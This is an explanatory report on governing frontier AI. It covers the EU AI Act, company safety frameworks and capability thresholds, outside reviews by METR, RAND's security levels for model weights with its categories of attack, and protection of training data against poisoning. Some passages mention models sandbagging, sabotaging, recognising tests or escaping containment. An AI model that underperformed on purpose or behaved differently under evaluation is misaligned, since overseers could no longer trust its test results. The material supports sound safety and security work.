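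Critics such as Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, say that the EU postponed the problem without fixing it. Raposo argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". According to the amendment's preamble, however, the EU aimed to make compliance easier without reducing the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, so it deliberately left the core requirements unchanged.

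Who is right depends on the type of system. For makers of regulated products, the changes are substantial. The definition of a safety component is narrower, machinery has a separate route, and the Commission can disapply particular AI Act requirements where product law already gives equal protection. For Firm A, the criticism is mostly fair. The amendment did not change the employment entry, the four exemptions or the profiling rule, so the firm gained only time and perhaps a shorter form. As a result, job applicants will wait sixteen months longer for the Act's protection against a badly built ranking tool.

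The high-risk rules do not apply to a system that was on the market before the deadline until its design changes significantly. The exception is a system meant for public authorities, whose provider has until 2 August 2030 to comply. One lawful sale before the deadline is enough, so if Firm A sold its first copy on 1 December 2027, it could go on selling the same version to private employers indefinitely without meeting the new requirements. This gives firms a reason to rush products out in the autumn of 2027. This incentive is weaker for a firm that keeps improving its product, because the first significant design change would bring in all the requirements at once.

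## Classifying a model by what it can do

Firm B's model has no single intended purpose, so the firm also has to classify it by its capabilities. The law leaves most of the choices to the developer, so Firm B names the dangers, picks the tests and judges the results under a frontier framework it wrote itself. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, lists twelve developers with published policies of this kind in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

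### From a list of dangers to a signed decision

Firm B begins by listing the ways its model could contribute to severe harm. Such lists usually include biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds large-scale manipulation, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds sabotage by AI systems that have wide access to sensitive assets. Each entry needs to describe how the model could lead to the harm, so that testers know what to look for. For example, an entry could be "a science graduate uses the model to make and release a known pathogen" rather than "biology", which is too vague to test.

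A list of dangers can't include those that nobody has thought of. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI's framework applies only to threats that someone has already named and can measure. OpenAI partly addresses this objection with a second list of areas for which it is still developing threat models and tests. One of these areas is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

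For each route, Firm B then sets a capability threshold, the minimum a model would need to be able to do for the route to work. For biology it chooses "significant help to people with basic scientific training". Firm B also needs a fixed baseline for measuring that help. Google DeepMind measures added harm against a world without generative AI, while Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best models of 2023. If Firm B compared its model with whatever was already on sale, each release might look only slightly more dangerous than the last and never cross the threshold.

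The organisation then chooses its evaluations. Automated question sets are cheap to run and easy to repeat. Sessions in which experts try to extract dangerous help are slower but reveal more, and trials with volunteers come closest to measuring the real danger but can take months. In all three, testers should give the model the tools, computing power and number of attempts that a determined attacker would. Research automation is an exception. Google DeepMind doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so it also looks at how much its models are speeding up its own work.

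Firm B also needs a safety margin, because the model will improve between assessments. Suppose its experts judge that a model scoring 75% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting might meet the biology threshold. The firm runs a full assessment every six months, and scores have been rising by 12 points between assessments. It allows another 5 points for abilities its testers fail to bring out, so it sets the alert level at 75 − 12 − 5 = 58%. The new model scores 61%, so the firm has to investigate now.

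If progress doubles, the expected gain becomes 24 points and the alert level falls to 46. The previous model scored 49, so it should already have set off the alert. Google DeepMind says it may adjust its alert thresholds or test more often for this reason. Anthropic dropped a fixed sixfold buffer in October 2024 because it thought the science of evaluations was too immature to support a precise one. That concern is fair, and Firm B's 75% is itself a guess, but a written figure is harder to change quietly as a launch date approaches.

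The firm can then conclude that the model has not reached the threshold, that it has, or that nobody can rule out that it has. Firm B treats the last two conclusions alike. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments.

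Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development, regardless of whether OpenAI plans to release it. However, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards.

Finally, somebody has to sign. At Anthropic, internal experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision. They pass it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors, and at least 200 employees receive the unredacted report. Firm B's own record should let somebody who was not in the room reconstruct the decision:

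- the exact version of the model, and which safeguards were off during testing
- the wording of the threshold on that date
- every test, including any that the team abandoned, with the tools and attempts it allowed
- the best evidence against the conclusion
- who decided, who disagreed, and what would reopen the question

### Three frameworks compared

The table uses version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy (July 2026), version 2 of OpenAI's (April 2025) and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's (April 2026).

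| Developer | Level | Trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Filters, controls on trusted users' access, adversarial testing and weight security |
| Anthropic | Novel chemical or biological weapons | Replaces scarce, world-leading expertise for a well-funded team | Similar protections across more uses, plus advice to policymakers |
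| Anthropic | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | Public account of capabilities, monitoring and risk |
| Anthropic | Automated research | Could replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or AI doubles the pace of progress | Security research, logging of all critical development work, outside review of Risk Reports |
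| OpenAI | High | Could amplify existing routes to severe harm | No release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |
| OpenAI | Critical | Could open unprecedented new routes to severe harm | Safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind | Tracked | Could contribute to significant but not severe harm | Proportionate safeguards and an assessment of the remaining risk |
| Google DeepMind | Critical | Could contribute to severe harm | Also a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) and a recommended security level |

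The developers differ most over internal use, which matters a great deal to Firm B. Google DeepMind requires a formal capability assessment before a new frontier model's first external release, but requires approval for high-risk internal use only when a model reaches its capability levels for AI research or misalignment. Anthropic publishes an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater research or sabotage risks than any it has already analysed. OpenAI's Critical level applies even if a model is never released.

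They can also take competitors into account. Google DeepMind may judge that a release adds little risk if equally capable public models have few safeguards. Anthropic separates what it plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The argument is reasonable for any one company, but if all of them use it, standards can fall across the industry. Anthropic's one check on this is that the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report when a comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead.

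### Risk tiers under the EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) turns much of this procedure into commitments. Signing is voluntary, but if the provider of a model with systemic risk doesn't sign, it has to show by other means that it complies with the AI Act. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

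For each risk, the signatory defines measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It also estimates when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached. Firm B might define three tiers for biology: having textbook knowledge, significantly helping novices, and replacing rare experts. Its current model is in the second tier. If a later model reached the third, the firm would have to define a fourth.

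As well as assigning the model a tier, Firm B must determine whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It must include a safety margin for later gains in capability, weak testing and safeguards that work less well than expected. A model in the second tier may be acceptable only with strong filters. If the risk is unacceptable, the firm may not continue developing, selling or using the model until it has dealt with that risk. California's law is weaker on this point. It makes large developers publish how they set and assess their thresholds, but it doesn't define an acceptable level of risk.

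### Biology: a threshold not crossed

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher of the company's two biology thresholds, which covers novel weapons. Anthropic already treated an earlier model as having reached the lower threshold, according to *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

A model crosses the higher threshold if a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities, could use it to do work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic suggests there are hundreds of such specialists. The weapon would also have to be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

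This is very hard to test directly. A developer can set design problems with known answers and ask specialists to mark the results, but nobody can safely run the whole project as an experiment. A verdict that a model has not crossed the threshold therefore depends on how experts interpret partial evidence. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed with Anthropic's verdict but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in advance.

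Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested novices more directly. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. Participants did practical tasks in a real laboratory that together modelled a virology workflow. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was significant either. After pooling the tasks, the team estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

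Models of that period already did well on written biology tests, so the trial is a reason not to treat a high score as proof that a novice could do the work. It is much weaker evidence that the models were harmless, because only about nine people finished the core tasks, too few to reveal a moderate effect. The models were also more than a year older than Mythos 5.2. The trial provides no evidence about Anthropic's higher threshold, which concerns trained teams. Firm B should treat written tests as an early warning and budget for a trial with people before relying on the tests for anything more.

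### Acceleration: a threshold met on expectation

Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion about AI research in the same month. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, it said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Days earlier, it had said in the filing only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra (2026) noted in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

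The policy permits this, because the threshold applies if the company observes or expects the pace of progress to double, with two years' progress made in one. If more computing and better methods normally make training nine times more effective in a year, doubling the pace would make it 81 times (9 × 9) more effective. The company must compare the new pace with the fastest pace it sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed much to the research. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the change.

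The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between August and October, Anthropic gave METR interviews with staff, internal training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most of METR's team concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A speed-up of around 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

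Part of the evidence was a score combining many benchmarks, which had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. If the rate exactly doubled, that would mean it would have reached about 1.2 times the earlier rate without AI.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She and the company may differ because they use different baselines. Brinsa reports that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which may make the later rise look larger. The policy uses the fastest sustained pace as its baseline. If that pace was, say, 15% above METR's baseline, a doubling by METR's measure would be only 1.74 times the policy's baseline. The public evidence is too uncertain to settle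 whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

Anthropic promises a full external review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses this threshold. If the company met the threshold because of models it has yet to build, it could argue that no current model triggers the review. Firm B can avoid this ambiguity by stating in its framework whether a threshold applies to a particular model or to the whole company.

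It should also decide what has to double. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress requires the methods behind the models to improve two to three times as fast. In a simple economic model where researchers' work and computing for experiments matter equally, research labour has to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. She raises the estimate to about ten because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times in informal polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence. In the same economic model, doubling researchers' productivity would speed up improvements in methods by only about 41%. A threshold based on productivity would therefore be reached much earlier than one based on progress.

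### Can a developer mark its own test?

Tests can miss a jump in capability because they have too few hard questions. METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated that the length of task the model completes half the time is at least 16 hours, with a range of 8.5 to 55 hours (The Decoder, *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also conclude that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

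In its section on sabotage by misaligned models, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) acknowledges that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic's policy now calls for a reasoned argument about risk, where earlier versions attached fixed lists of controls to each level. This is more flexible, but a good argument still needs measurements. Firm B's alert level works only if progress is fairly smooth, so the firm should also run a full assessment after any major change in training method, regardless of the model's scores.

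A developer can also change the threshold it applies. Anthropic revised its research threshold in April 2026 and again in July, the month before a Risk Report that applied it. The July version clarifies that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI makes progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which has proved difficult to define, and it publishes a log of every change. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls that framework's governance section thin and finds too much reliance on internal judgement. Google DeepMind accepts that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

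Companies that assess their own models do not always reach the convenient conclusion, as Anthropic's November decision on acceleration shows. But METR's reviews show how much readers can miss without an outside reviewer. METR (2026) examined the automated-research section of Anthropic's February report and agreed that the risk was very low, but found that the report's evidence was inadequate to establish this. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

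The judgement in the August report was less clear-cut. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, the company gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

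SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic was "less confident" than before that it remained below the threshold. Sam McCandlish, who signs these decisions as Responsible Scaling Officer, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that the size of the speed-up was hard to estimate. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other laboratories go faster. This commercial reason is believable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word.

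Outside reviewers have worked under different terms. METR (2026) checked Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, relying mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. It had ten working days to run a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could edit the summary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also demand an external review, but it had not done so for the August report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

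If Firm B hires a reviewer, it should settle the terms before anyone knows the result. The reviewer needs the unredacted report, access to the model, and a contractual right to publish its conclusions and to say where redactions affected them.

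## Controlling access to model weights

Firm B can change a stolen password, but it can't delete a stolen copy of its model weights, or check whether the thief has kept a promise to delete it. Nor can it switch the copy off, correct a fault in it or see what people do with it. The copy runs without the filters and monitoring on Firm B's servers. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, adds that a thief can remove the model's safety training. Firm B therefore has to prevent the theft, or stop it while the copy is leaving its systems.

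### RAND's attackers and security levels

The standard analysis of weight theft is RAND (2024). RAND researchers interviewed more than thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them against real organisations.

| Category | Vectors | What it involves |
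|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting software flaws to make a computer obey the attacker |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Using somebody else's login, often by deceiving them |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Defeating the system that checks who may enter |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finding a badly configured server or a less protected copy |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Abusing machine-learning software, or imitating a model from its answers |
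| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping, or reaching computers that have no network connection |
| Physical access | 7 | Anything from slipping into a building to a military takeover |
| Supply chain | 3 | Coming in through a supplier's product, code or staff |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing, pressuring or planting an employee |

RAND also sorted attackers into five classes by their skill and resources, and defined a security level (SL) to match each class.

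| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multi-factor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Narrow interfaces, two independent layers of defence |
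| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, about 100 security staff, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight layers |

An independent layer is one that should hold even if every other layer has failed. RAND recommends so many at the higher levels because states know of many software flaws that nobody else does.

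The experts scored how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker. Eight vectors were probably infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for states, so a company that has planned only for criminals may have no defence against those vectors. The experts agreed fairly closely about the weaker attackers but much less about states. RAND thinks its scores for states may be too low, because most state operations never become public.

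Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

### From an inventory to narrow interfaces

Firm B starts by making an inventory of every copy of its model weights. Training left dozens of checkpoints, and engineers made more copies for testing. The firm might find 60 complete sets of weights, of which it uses nine. If it deletes 40 of the unused sets and moves the other 11 into one archive, it has ten places left to guard. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice are expected to keep an inventory of this kind.

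The firm then moves the remaining copies onto a few centrally managed servers. At SL3 these machines do no other work, and staff can't make an extra copy for convenience. The firm encrypts the files and stores the keys in a separate system. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve any full copy, for example to set up a new data centre.

Firm A can stop near this point. RAND has published a separate table of basic controls that suits the firm well: a central inventory of models, encrypted storage on servers instead of laptops, access by job role, and regular backups. RAND also recommends hashing, which computes a short fingerprint of the weights file that changes if anyone alters a single weight. Hashing costs almost nothing and may be Firm A's most useful control, because the firm has more reason to fear tampering with its rankings than theft.

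Firm B next applies least privilege, the rule that each person or program gets only the access its task needs. Staff who work with the weights log in with a physical security key as well as a password, and their permissions expire. For SL3, RAND suggests allowing at most 100 people to run their own code on the weights with restricted output, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. Some of the experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access is cut to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

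Approval by two people protects against one dishonest employee or one stolen login. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a system in which an employee who needs the weights must use a physical key and give a reason, a second person must approve the request, and the permission expires automatically. The two-person rule must also cover changes to the software that guards the weights, or an attacker could rewrite that software. At SL4, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours to such changes, so that somebody who has taken over two employees' computers can't make one overnight.

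Most staff never need to read the weights. A tester only has to send and receive text, and a researcher can fine-tune the model through a program that exchanges training signals without revealing the file. The security team has to check each of these interfaces, because a tool that returned one weight at a time would let anyone who ran it often enough copy the whole model.

RAND would let researchers who need more freedom run any code they like on a server that strictly limits its output, or work in a room with no network, where nobody may bring devices in or out. This step would hinder researchers more than the earlier ones, because popular software for debugging and for studying a model's internals needs full access to the weights and would not work under these rules.

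### Limiting outgoing data

The weights are far larger than most things that need to leave the servers, and a developer can exploit this by capping the outgoing flow. The time a theft takes is:

time = size of the copy ÷ outgoing rate

A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Transferring the weights out takes 8,000 seconds (2.2 hours) at 1 gigabit per second, or 10 million seconds (116 days) at 100 kilobytes per second.

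The 116-day figure is too optimistic, because a thief can compress the copy. RAND notes that models still perform decently with only 4 bits per parameter, which halves the size. Many large models also consist of partly separate "experts", and a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. RAND advises developers to assume that the effective size is at most a tenth of the file size.

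| What the thief takes | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 100 kilobytes per second | At 5% of the file per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 116 days | 20 years |
| 4-bit copy | 500 gigabytes | 1.1 hours | 58 days | 10 years |
| A quarter of the 4-bit copy | 125 gigabytes | 17 minutes | 14 days | 2.5 years |
| RAND's tenfold discount | 100 gigabytes | 13 minutes | 12 days | 2 years |

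The last column uses RAND's example of a limit for SL4, which works out at about 1.6 kilobytes per second.

A cap only delays a thief, so its value depends on how quickly the firm notices a leak. If a leak of 100 kilobytes per second goes undetected for 60 days, the thief has 518 gigabytes, enough for a complete 4-bit copy. Unauthorised access can last for weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw to reach Anthropic's models, and that the route stayed open for several weeks before an outsider alerted the company in April 2026, though nobody took any weights.

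Firm B can therefore calculate its cap from its detection time. Its 400 billion parameters take up 400 gigabytes at one byte each, or 40 gigabytes after the tenfold reduction. If the firm is confident of noticing a leak within 90 days, it needs a cap of about 5 kilobytes per second.

RAND's example figures for SL3 are hard to reconcile for a 1-terabyte model. RAND suggests letting less than 1% of the weights out per year in total, but also suggests allowing up to 50 accounts to take out 1 gigabyte a month each, which could add up to 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of the model. A single dishonest researcher would need 83 years to remove the whole model, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need only 20 months, or two months if a tenth of the model were enough. Firm B should cap the total as well as each account's share.

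A cap on outbound data also limits the answers sent to customers. At roughly four bytes per token, 1.6 kilobytes per second carries about 400 tokens a second, far too few for a busy commercial service. This may be one reason RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about these limits. Some thought a cap would hardly affect legitimate work, while others called it both ineffective and severely harmful. The cap makes most sense on research servers, which need to send out less data. It does little to protect a small model. Firm A's 16 gigabytes of weights could be copied out in about two minutes at 1 gigabit per second, and in under two days even at 100 kilobytes per second.

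### Encryption in use, insiders and outside tests

Ordinary encryption protects a file in storage or in transit, but a computer has to decrypt the weights to use them. Confidential computing decrypts them inside a sealed part of the hardware that runs only approved code and releases only the model's answers. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this would be a major improvement, although in 2024 it was not ready for production. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, still found gaps. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory protection depends on a separate processor, and commercial products generally don't claim to resist physical attacks. Firm B should use confidential computing where it can, but it still needs guards and locked doors.

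An organisation also has to screen the people it trusts. At SL3, RAND recommends background checks for all employees, extensive screening every six months for those with access to weights or other sensitive systems, and an easy way to report suspicions. It cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40% of cases people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. SL4 adds closer monitoring, modelled on government programmes. Privacy law may limit this monitoring, and Thiergart and colleagues list it as an unsolved problem in California and Illinois.

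Outside testers then try to break in. At SL2, an accredited company does this before the firm calls its system secure. At SL3, the firm gives an elite team its designs, its code and an employee's login, and the team tests each layer of defence separately. The system fails the test if any layer fails. At SL4, a team starts from the server that holds the weights and looks for ways to get data out, while automated software continually tries to do the same.

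### What developers have reached

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before determining whether the model needed them. The protections included more than 100 new security controls, among them two-person approval, a list of programs permitted on staff computers and "preliminary" limits on outgoing data. About 5.2% of its employees worked in security or closely related jobs.

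The ASL-3 standard covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and untargeted state campaigns. It doesn't cover states that target Anthropic specifically or "sophisticated" insiders, whom the company defines as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. ASL-3 therefore doesn't cover the employees best placed to steal the model. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, so ASL-3 and SL3 are not equivalent.

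The post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic probably falls short even of its own standard. It interprets "corporate espionage teams" as including teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all sell cloud computing. Whether the criticism is right depends partly on whether a cloud company's staff count as corporate spies, whom the standard covers, or as sophisticated insiders, whom it doesn't. Anthropic could settle this by stating in the standard which group they belong to.

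Anthropic has since reported progress in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By 19 October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security and run workloads there to measure how much productivity was lost, though it had not focused on physical security to match. It plans to use isolated environments soon to run some systems that answer requests. Its broader goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. Anthropic says security depends on the weakest link, so the improvements it leaves out could matter more than the number it finishes.

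Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much further behind. This is weak evidence, because she described it as her own estimate and she co-leads a group that promotes SL5. It is also eighteen months old. Outsiders can't easily produce a better estimate, because companies have good reason to keep the details of their defences secret.

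General security certificates aren't enough either. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* concludes that the most widely used standards were not designed for AI training. NIST has drafted guidance for AI data centres and took comments until 25 September 2026, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*.

### The SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force published a first draft of a standard for the top level in March 2026. The task force is a non-profit that brings together security engineers from frontier laboratories, government specialists and data-centre companies. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft as a supplement to NIST's general catalogue of security controls. It contains 43 controls in ten families, from access control to supply chains, and assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up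 to $1 billion.

One design puts the weights in "weight enclaves" inside a larger network that has no outside connections. Only tested and signed code runs in an enclave, so researchers can't experiment interactively there. They can try out new code, including code that AI models write, on confined machines elsewhere in the network. Hardware limits how much data can leave each enclave.

Each enclave occupies a single site, and large amounts of data move between enclaves on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. The public also cannot reach any part of the network, so Firm B could not sell access to a model directly from it. The design is mainly for a laboratory that is close to automating its own research and whose model is worth more to it internally than as a product.

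The draft concentrates on items that take years to prepare. Firm B would need:

- buildings that meet US government rules for handling secret intelligence, with shielding against electronic eavesdropping
- chips with security features that the manufacturer has to include at the design stage
- a vetting programme with five levels of sensitivity, and enough cleared staff to keep two people present in secure areas
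- suppliers whose parts it can inspect and test for tampering

The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. If Firm B wanted SL5 in place by January 2029, its buildings, chips and staff would have to be ready by about July 2028. If it started in December 2026, it would have just over a year and a half to prepare them.

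The draft doesn't yet set the cap on outgoing data, and it leaves open whether private vetting can stop a state from placing or recruiting an insider. A company's own security chief would certify its buildings, which the draft says may not provide meaningful assurance.

### Choosing a level

The developer should first identify who would gain from stealing the model. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, based on the model's current and expected capabilities. The goal must cover at least outside criminals and insiders, which is close to RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3). California requires large frontier developers to explain in their frameworks how they secure unreleased weights, but lets them choose the level of security.

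Firm B's current model significantly helps novices with biological weapons, so small groups without state backing would gain most from a stolen copy. This suggests the model needs SL3 protection. If the next model can automate AI research, states will want it, and Firm B will need at least SL4.

In its policy, Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" across the industry for models that enable novel weapons or automate research. Its own plan for automated research includes completing ambitious security research projects. Anthropic announced in November that it had met its research threshold, so the recommendation already applies to it, but its published goals don't commit it to a date for reaching that level.

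A developer should also compare its model with those anyone can already download. The Code of Practice exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than at least one model with publicly available weights. A thief would gain little from stealing a model that is worse than a free alternative. On a literal reading, the exemption doesn't apply if the best open model is only equally capable. Comparing general ability alone is risky, because Firm B's older model might score lower than an open one on most tests but higher on virology. If the older model is also behind on dangerous capabilities, Firm B can relax its protection and spend the money on newer models. The commitment doesn't apply to Firm A because its base model is public and has no systemic risk.

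Finally, access controls slow research. If 100 researchers each lose 20 minutes a day to approvals, Firm B loses the work of about four people. If an isolated network slowed 400 researchers by 20%, the firm would lose the work of 80. The first loss is easy to accept, but the second is a reason to put only the most dangerous model on the isolated network.

### Whether anyone can reach the top level

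In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts disagreed widely about what could stop the strongest states. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 controls would be enough against every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation.

Thiergart believes the industry is about three years late but can still succeed. She lists serious obstacles. Many technical staff are not US citizens, government clearances take too long, and dividing researchers into sealed groups would slow them down too much. Few engineers would agree to move to a remote data centre. She also thinks no system could contain a superintelligent model indefinitely. But even imperfect protection would make attacks much more expensive, which is a good reason to build it.

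Others doubt that anything less than SL5 is worth aiming for with the most powerful models. A reader of *The Checklist*, an essay on what AI safety will require, objected to its apparent target of about SL4. The essay predicted that the weights of such models would be among the most sought-after resources in history, and SL4 is not meant to stop a state's top-priority operations. The objection is sound, but SL5 is not yet available.

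A model that serves customers over the internet can't meet SL5 as the task force now describes it, but one used internally at a single site has a better chance. Even for that model, SL5 may arrive too late. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, at least a year before the task force's target. Until SL5 exists, Firm B can keep its strongest model on a few research servers that take no customer traffic, where a cap of 5 kilobytes per second harms its business least.

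## Controlling access to training data, code and research findings

At Firm B's cap of 5 kilobytes per second, a thief would need about three months to copy out even a tenth of its 400-gigabyte weights file. But the thief could copy a page describing its best training method, about 3 kilobytes, in under a second. The cap also doesn't stop anyone from tampering with the training data for the next model.

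A developer must therefore also keep some of its data secret, such as personal records and licensed text, and prevent valuable research findings from leaking. It must keep all its training data unaltered, so that nobody can poison it by adding examples that teach the model something harmful. Secrecy depends mainly on who can read a file, and integrity on who can change it. Attackers can poison even data that needs no secrecy, such as public web pages.

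### Firm A's applicant records

Suppose Firm A has 500,000 old applications from 40 employers, and the applications average 2,000 tokens each. Its fine-tuning run goes through them twice, for a total of 2 billion tokens.

Firm A first records which employer supplied each batch and when, what the applicants were told about its use, and what the contract allows. For bought or downloaded data, the record would include the licence. Auditors who follow Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) will review dataset licences and suppliers' contracts, so the record will be useful in an audit too. If an employer can't show that it had the right to share the applications, Firm A leaves them out.

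The firm then appoints an owner for the data, preferably someone whose own deadlines don't depend on it. The owner decides how sensitive the data is and who may use it. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with other agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends that an AI system's output generally get the same classification as its input. Firm A should therefore protect its rankings as strictly as the applications.

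Next, the firm separates the right to read from the right to write. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends least privilege in training environments as a defence against both theft and poisoning. At Firm A it could look like this:

| Person or program | Can read | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Intake program | New uploads from employers | Adds files, but can't edit or delete old ones |
| Two data engineers | Original and masked applications | Propose changes to the masked set |
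| Data owner | All of the data and the change log | Approves or rejects changes, but makes none |
| Three training engineers | Masked applications | Nothing |
| Training program | One approved version | Writes only weights and logs |
| Bias tester | Masked applications, plus health data in a separate store | Nothing |

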